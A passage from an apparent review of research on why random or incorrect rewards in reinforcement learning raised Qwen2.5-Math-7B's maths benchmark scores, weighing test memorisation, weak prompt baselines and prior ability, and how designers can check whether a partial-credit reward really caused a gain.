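Others suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and incorrect rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, a competition held too late to be in the training data, fit this suspicion. All the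 rewards except the one for right answers changed the AIME score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the untrained model's score was too low to be a fair starting point, because a better prompt alone would have raised it. Shao and colleagues had themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could improve the score considerably.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random words. The results differed greatly depending on whether a maths instruction came with the strings. The paper concludes that the gains depend on what the model can already do and on how the prompt brings it out. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unresolved, since the studies used different models, prompts and limits on the updates.

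The dispute affects how designers should test partial credit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a reward for format alone raised the score by 13.8 points, less than random rewards did. If a designer adds a format reward when training such a model and its accuracy improves, the improvement may have nothing to do with the format. Comparing that run with one on random rewards, and repeating both with a different family of models, would help show whether the partial credit caused the improvement.
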